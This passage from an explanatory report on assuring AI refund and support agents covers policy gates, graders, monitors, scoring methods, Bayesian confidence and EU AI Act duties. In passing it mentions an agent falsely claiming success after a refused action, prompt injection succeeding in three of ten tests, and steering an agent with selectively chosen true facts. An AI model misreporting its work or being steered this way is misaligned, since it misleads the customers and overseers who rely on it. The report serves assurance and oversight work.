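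Risk claims also weaken as the number of rules grows. If a company had a 1% upper bound on the chance of breaking each of twenty rules, the upper bound on the chance of breaking at least one would be 20%. Confidence in that combined bound would also be lower, because any of the twenty bounds could be wrong.

### A guarantee for a different system

Neither the agent with the gate nor the agent without it has evidence for all eight rules. The seven suite claims describe the agent without the gate, which restored 30 lines against the policy. There are no recorded runs of the agent with the gate, which is the one the gate's guarantee describes. Under Huang's ledger, results for one system can't be transferred to the other, so a supplier can't combine the guarantee with the seven claims and report that its agent keeps eight rules.

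The distinction matters because a refusal changes the rest of the run. If the call to restore the line is refused, the agent might transfer the customer, try another way to restore the line, or wrongly say that it is working. A recording can't show which the agent would do, because the call succeeded in the recorded run.

Live experiments with other gates have had mixed results. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a gate from the airline policy in τ²-bench. The gate raised one agent's success rate from 39% to 54%, but made no difference to a smaller agent that rarely broke the policy.

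Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, compared two gates on airline tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without a gate, the agent succeeded in all four attempts on 72% of tasks. One gate used a language model that read the whole conversation and told the agent what was missing, and it raised this figure to 78%. The other used fixed code that couldn't read the conversation. It blocked many legitimate actions, and the figure fell to 58%. On all 114 telecom tasks, with GPT 5.4 as the agent, the language model gate raised the number of tasks with four successes out of four from 22 to 23.

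In Im's study, gates that relied on a small language model didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. Im traced two runs in which the strictest version blocked valid requests. In one, the gate kept only the first 800 characters of each message, but the order status it needed began at character 950. Huang's gate is a simple rule and wouldn't have that fault, but only live runs can show whether an agent behind it would serve customers well.

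### One reading of twenty rules

Huang, the study's only author, also co-wrote the papers that introduced the full versions of the rule-extraction method, the support checker and the predictor. The study uses simpler stand-ins for these methods, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the full versions. A language model, not a person, audited the two support tests.

A second program, written separately from the same rule texts, agreed with the rule checker on all 9,120 verdicts. This makes a coding error unlikely but doesn't test the rules themselves. People reviewed the twenty rules and corrected two, but Im's study suggests that careful readers can still disagree about a policy. Two people who read the same airline and retail policies agreed in 65% of cases on whether a run complied, and in 74% after they met to align their criteria. Huang published the rules and the verdict on every run,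 so others can repeat the count with a different interpretation.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost two years old, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current agents. The arguments about shared labels and about the violations that a grader passes don't depend on the model.

### The 49 runs that no method flagged

No method flagged the remaining 49 runs. The grader passed them all, and the agent broke none of the nineteen rules that counted towards the total. The support checker found no unsupported data sale or claim of success, and the predictor raised no alarm.

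These results don't show that the agent followed the company's policy in those runs. It followed the excluded formatting rule in only four of the 456 runs, so it must have broken that rule in at least 45 of the 49. It may also have broken rules outside the twenty, given bad advice during the conversation, or acted on an outdated record.

Huang describes another type of failure that none of the methods would detect. Someone could give an agent only true facts, but choose them so that it reaches a false conclusion. Every action would still appear to have support. To detect this, an assessor would first have to write a rule about it, and would need to know where the facts came from and what was left out.

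An independent reviewer could read the 49 runs and look for failures that the five methods weren't designed to find. This could establish much of what happened in those runs, and any failure the reviewer found could become a new rule for checking the other 407.

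## Whether the evidence can be reduced to one assurance score

Whoever decides on the refund agent has to approve or reject it. If the evidence is a 97% success rate, a month of clean monitor reports and a gate that misses two tools, that person will probably combine the results by forming an overall impression. People who favour a single assurance score prefer to combine them explicitly, using weights that colleagues can see and challenge.

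A score also saves reading. A board with 300 agents can't study 300 files, and a buyer with five offers wants to rank them. Words aren't obviously safer than numbers, either. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. But they also describe how, before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious worries about rubber seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

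### A score built from control tests

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose a detailed scoring method in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*. They argue that there are too few auditors to review agents that companies create and replace at machine speed. They say AI assurance should follow cybersecurity, where many companies moved from periodic audits to continuous measurement.

The method starts with a claim that management is willing to stand behind. Staff divide the claim into objectives and risks, and attach pass/fail tests to each risk. They give each item a weight and a minimum success rate. Software then takes the weighted average of the test results under each risk, compares it with that risk's minimum, and repeats the calculation at each level up to the original claim.

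The worked example concerns a fictional firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. Its board claims that the system protects data and resists manipulation.

| Branch | Control test | Weight in branch | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (60% of the total) | Sensitivity labels on files | 35% | 78% |
| | Block on summarising sensitive files | 35% | 85% |
| | Logging of interactions | 20% | 95% |
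| | Control of outside AI apps | 10% | 90% |
| User interaction (40% of the total) | Resistance to simulated attacks | 50% | 70% |
| | Live blocking of abusive prompts | 30% | 80% |
| | Login checks | 20% | 90% |

Data protection scores 85% and user interaction 77%. Each branch needs 80%, so user interaction fails. The overall score is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 77%, or 81.8%, above the board's threshold of 80%. The firm therefore gets "Green with Exceptions", although prompt injection worked in three of ten attempts.

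Lupo and colleagues recognise that averages can dilute local failures. They argue that these failures won't be overlooked, because the software checks every branch separately before averaging, records each failure and starts a repair process. That is an advantage over reporting only a percentage. But the board claimed that the system both protects data and resists manipulation, and the evidence that it resists manipulation fell short. With the other results unchanged, attacks could succeed 39% of the time and the claim would still be rated green. If every data test had scored 100%, they could succeed 84% of the time.

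Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, which would put the overall score between 75% and 86%. The firm can't tell whether the score is above its threshold. Lupo and colleagues leave methods that account for such uncertainty to future research.

The same paper uses a stricter rule to rate thirteen existing assurance frameworks on governance, operations and audit. Under that rule, strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another. The rule is meant to stop good results from masking bad ones, and it would have turned the Copilot claim red.

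### Two agents with a score of 92

Suppose the shop has to choose between two refund agents and scores the evidence for each out of 100.

| Evidence | What the score measures | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic tests | Share of tests passed | 95 | 100 |
| Evals | Share of trial requests handled correctly | 90 | 100 |
| Runtime verification | Share of live runs with no violation | 90 | 100 |
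| Operational validation | Share of pilot targets met | 85 | 100 |
| Enforced controls | Share of tools covered by the refund limit | 100 | 60 |
| **Average** | | **92** | **92** |

Agent Y has five tools that can give away money, and its approval gate covers only three of them. Nothing outside the model stops it from issuing €340 in store credit or sending a free €340 replacement without approval. It hasn't done so yet, which is why its other scores are perfect. Agent X can't break the approval rule with any tool, and the rules it has broken are lesser ones, such as the rule to send a confirmation.

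The tie depends on giving every kind of evidence the same weight. If controls have weight *w* and the other four share the rest equally, agent X scores 90 + 10*w* and agent Y scores 100 − 40*w*.

| Weight on controls | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 96 |
| 20% | 92 | 92 |
| 40% | 94 | 84 |

Anyone who sees the results before choosing the weights can therefore choose the winner. Supporters of scores point out that publishing the weights lets colleagues object, but it's hard to see how they would settle the argument, because no experiment can establish whether controls should get 10% or 40% of the weight.

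The equal scores also don't show how much the remaining work differs. An engineer might extend agent Y's gate to the other two tools in an afternoon, but agent X needs its model to make better decisions, which could take months.

### Four faults in the average

The most obvious fault of an average is that high scores for some kinds of evidence can offset a fatal gap in another. The shop can fix this by setting a minimum for each kind, such as 100 for controls, so that Agent Y fails whatever its average. The average is then useful only for ranking the agents that meet every minimum.

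Taking the minimum score doesn't solve the problem of different scales. Lupo and colleagues compare their score to a supermarket bill, which totals many different items, but a bill works because every item is priced in the same currency. If agent X passes 95 of 100 tests and its engineers add 100 easy ones, its test score rises to 97.5 with the same five failures. One point on the eval, by contrast, means about 100 customers a month. And agent Y's 60 for controls doesn't mean that its gate would stop 60% of forbidden payments, because a customer who discovers that the agent hands out store credit will ask for it.

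The five results may also describe different systems. For example, the engineers may have tested today's release, run the eval before the last change to the prompt, and held the pilot with an older model. The average would then not describe any system that anyone has run. Huang's ledger avoids this problem by naming the system in every entry.

Finally, an average can count the same evidence twice. This would happen if it included results from both a grader and a monitor that use the shop's approval script, or from both Huang's grader and the predictor trained on that grader's verdicts.

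### Why the Princeton score leaves out safety

Some averages are reasonable. Rabanser and colleagues needed one to see whether agents had become more reliable over two years of model releases:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

They also calculate a safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep this score out of the overall figure because safety violations are "a tail phenomenon", meaning the danger lies in rare, extreme cases. An agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

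That agent would have a safety score of 0.99. If its other three scores were each 0.80, adding safety as a fourth, equally weighted score would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so other results can't offset any deterioration in it.

The safety score has the same weakness to a lesser degree. An agent with one violation of the highest severity in 100 runs scores 0.99, as does an agent with four minor violations in 100 runs. A shop that used this measure would still need to count its severe violations separately.

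### A probability instead of a score

A better way to combine the evidence is to estimate the probability that the agent will fail, given everything the shop knows. This puts all the evidence on one scale, and probability theory supplies the rules for combining it.

Suppose an auditor thinks, before testing, that there is a 70% chance that the refund gate covers every tool. The auditor then attempts an unapproved €340 payment through each tool on a list, and the gate refuses them all. A complete gate would always pass this test. An incomplete one would pass 20% of the time, because the list might omit the tool with the gap. By Bayes' theorem, which gives the new probability of a claim after new evidence, the chance that the gate is complete is now

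0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 92%

Next, the monitor reports no violation for a month. If the agent would leave a gap unused in half of all months, this raises the probability to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5), or 96%. But if the monitor works from the same list as the auditor, it can't detect payments through a tool missing from that list, so the clean month leaves the probability at 92%. Bayesian combination can therefore avoid double counting, provided someone knows how the two pieces of evidence are related.

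When there is more evidence to combine, engineers draw these relationships as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain fact to the facts that depend on it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's software testing example, faulty software has a 33% chance of passing its tests, partly because the expected results are often wrong. Requiring a properly testable specification reduces this to 13%. They admit that the input probabilities were "plucked from the air", but they value the exercise because it revealed where the argument was weak.

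### When more good evidence lowers confidence

A second favourable result can, counterintuitively, reduce confidence in a safety claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007) showed this in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, using a Bayesian network for a safety system with one line of argument based on statistical testing and another based on verification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second line reduced the doubt about the claim to a third. But with other inputs, an entirely supportive second line left less confidence than the first line alone. They took no position on how often this happens when real experts judge real systems.

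The refund agent shows how this can happen. Suppose the shop is 80% confident that its agent is good, meaning that it breaks the approval rule only occasionally. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the monitor is broken and never reports anything. When the monitor works, a good agent gets a clean report in half of all months, while a bad agent gets one in 1% of months.

| Possibility | At the start | After one clean month | After two |
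|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, working monitor | 76% | 88% | 79% |
| Bad agent, working monitor | 19% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Good agent, broken monitor | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Bad agent, broken monitor | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| **Good agent, in total** | **80%** | **97.2%** | **95.8%** |

The first clean month nearly rules out a bad agent with a working monitor. After two clean months, the shop has reason to suspect the monitor, because even a good agent would probably have caused a report by then. If the monitor is broken, the lack of reports is no evidence about the agent. An engineer can test the monitor by giving it an invented violation. Averaging the favourable results would not have revealed the need for this test.

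### The dispute over confidence calculations

Safety engineers have argued about such calculations for decades, mostly for assurance cases. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in the argument of an assurance case. Five used Bayesian networks, six used related theories of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, made small changes to the inventors' own examples and found that nine of the twelve methods could then give implausible answers.

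One of Graydon and Holloway's cases is an argument that engineers have dealt with all 21 hazards of a system. When the evidence for one hazard turned from good to very bad, the calculated support for the whole argument fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still accepted it. They then relabelled 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence were unchanged, but the support fell to 0.08 and the method rejected the argument.

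Another method gave 90% confidence in a system's safety when the list of hazards was almost certainly complete, and 86% when it was almost certainly incomplete. A third method could give its top score to a hazard log written by one completely incompetent engineer and checked by another, because its questions covered whether the engineers were independent and whether records about their competence existed.

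The inventors had little evidence that their twelve methods worked. Only two had been assessed empirically, one in an experiment with 31 students and the other in a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on these methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service. They suggested testing whether a method gives similar results when different assessors use it, whether it gives similar results for equivalent arguments, and whether low confidence predicts accidents.

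Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples arise because most methods use one calculation for several purposes. In their own method, Assurance 2.0, assessors first look for objections and check that the argument is logically sound, which requires every supporting claim to be true. They assign a probability only to an argument that passes. The argument about 21 hazards would fail the soundness check, because nobody could accept the claim about the badly supported hazard.

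Their calculation also depends on how the supporting claims relate to one another. They show what happens with three claims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence:

| Relationship between the claims | Combined confidence |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about how they are related | At least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the risk | 85% |
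| Their support overlaps completely | 90% |
| Each removes doubts about the same thing, independently of the others | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, so nobody can calculate a meaningful figure without understanding the argument. The third row also shows when a weighted average is correct. The claims must cover separate parts of the risk, and each claim's weight must equal its share of the risk. Splitting one hazard into ten then makes no difference, because the ten share its weight. Graydon and Holloway noticed that the published examples that weighted hazards all weighted them equally. The five kinds of evidence about the refund agent don't meet these conditions, because several of them concern the same unapproved payment.

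The reply deals with the counterexamples, but it does so by basing the crucial decision on a yes-or-no check. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and want the probability mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work is worthwhile. Slides from a talk by Bloomfield (NCC Group, 2024) describe the purpose as exploring trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". The report on the new method also contains no experiment on whether assessors who use it make better decisions, so it doesn't supply the evidence Graydon and Holloway wanted.

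One of its formulas is useful even with rough numbers. The expected loss is the confidence in the argument times the loss if it is right, plus the remaining doubt times the loss if it is wrong. Suppose the shop is 95% confident that its gate is complete, and expects to lose €500 a month if it is and €20,000 if it isn't. The expected loss is 0.95 × €500 + 0.05 × €20,000, or €1,475 a month. More than two-thirds of that comes from the 5% chance of a gap, so another search for uncovered tools is probably worth more than a slightly better prompt.

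### Seven parts at 99.3%

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate confidence in the claim that deploying one of the most capable AI models posed no unacceptable cyber risk, because it couldn't give attackers meaningful help. They applied two methods by Bloomfield and Rushby to a small, seven-part fragment of the argument. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. They doubted that anyone could justify such figures for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

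Barrett and colleagues note that their fragment required every part to hold independently, and that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending the two methods for general use, because they give very low figures for almost any large argument. But they still consider multiplication correct for steps that must all succeed in turn. In another example from Barrett and colleagues, a company must detect a new kind of attack, revise its safety case and take its model offline, all within a week. Confidence in these steps is 48%, 81% and 56%, each assuming the previous ones succeeded. Multiplying these figures gives about 22% confidence in the whole plan, which is a good reason to be concerned about it.

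Barrett and colleagues recommend assessing confidence despite the difficulty, because looking for doubts improves the safety case. They also want people outside the company to search for flaws.

### One page for the refund agent

A one-page assurance case can keep most of the convenience of a score. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, list what a requirement should state: the claim, the test method, the acceptance criterion, the population, the workload, the version and the treatment of uncertainty. They also suggest labels for how well something meets a requirement, including "sufficient", "partially sufficient" and "not yet demonstrated". The list is sensible, but they illustrate the framework with a fictional bank and haven't yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

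The page might look like this for release 14 of the refund agent, with invented results. The overall claim is that the agent is fit to handle this shop's refunds for the next three months, unless someone changes the system.

| Claim | Evidence | Version | Main assumption | Minimum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The approval script applies the €200 rule | All 24 tests pass | 14 | The expected results are right | Every test passes | Sufficient |
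| The agent handles requests correctly | 485 of 500 random requests (95.5% to 98.5%) | 14 | Future requests resemble these | Lower end at least 95% | Sufficient |
| The agent keeps the approval rule in live use | No violation in 670 large refunds (upper bound 0.45%) | 14 | The traces are complete and the monitor works | Upper bound below 0.5% | Sufficient |
| Customers don't give up more often than with staff | Randomised trial with 6,700 requests per group: 4.1% gave up, against 4.6% with staff | 14 | Neither group delayed the other | At most 1 point worse, at 95% confidence | Sufficient |
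| No tool can give away more than €200 without approval | Unapproved €340 attempts through five tools; the gate refused three | 14 | The list of tools is complete | All five refused | Partially sufficient |
| The agent can't pay out more than €30,000 a day | The provider refused a payment above the limit | 13, old account | The agent can't raise the limit | Refusal on the current account | Not yet demonstrated |

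The decision is "not yet", and the page shows what has to change. Testing the daily limit on the current account takes minutes. The shop can extend the gate to the two uncovered tools or take them away from the agent. Either choice changes the agent system, so the engineer has to repeat at least part of the eval. For example, an agent that can no longer send replacements will handle broken phone cases differently.

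The minimums are judgements, like weights, but people can discuss them in terms of consequences. An upper bound of 0.5% means up to five unapproved large refunds a month, and the shop's owner can decide whether that is tolerable. A weight of 20% doesn't correspond to any consequence the owner could judge in this way. The shop should set the minimums before it sees the results, and anyone who later accepts a near miss should write down why.

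A one-page case can still omit an important claim. This one, for example, has no claim about promises the shop can't keep, so someone should read it just to look for missing claims.

A board with 300 agents can use a list of the minimums each agent hasn't met instead of reading 300 pages. Software could produce this list from the records that Lupo and colleagues propose, if their method were changed so that the whole claim fails when an essential branch fails. Scores remain useful for narrower comparisons, such as ranking five suppliers' agents by their success rates on the same 500 requests.

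### Separate duties in European law

The EU AI Act also keeps several kinds of evidence apart. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 9 requires testing before release, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. These are separate duties, so a provider with excellent test results must still monitor the system after release. The high-risk list includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring but not shop refunds, so the refund agent would probably fall outside these rules.

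The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. A company with a high-risk system should check the amended text before relying on either pair of dates.

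Makers of medical devices already have related duties under other laws. Mirto and colleagues note that the EU's medical device rules require them to monitor their products after they go on sale, and that US guidance covers plans for changing AI-enabled devices after approval.
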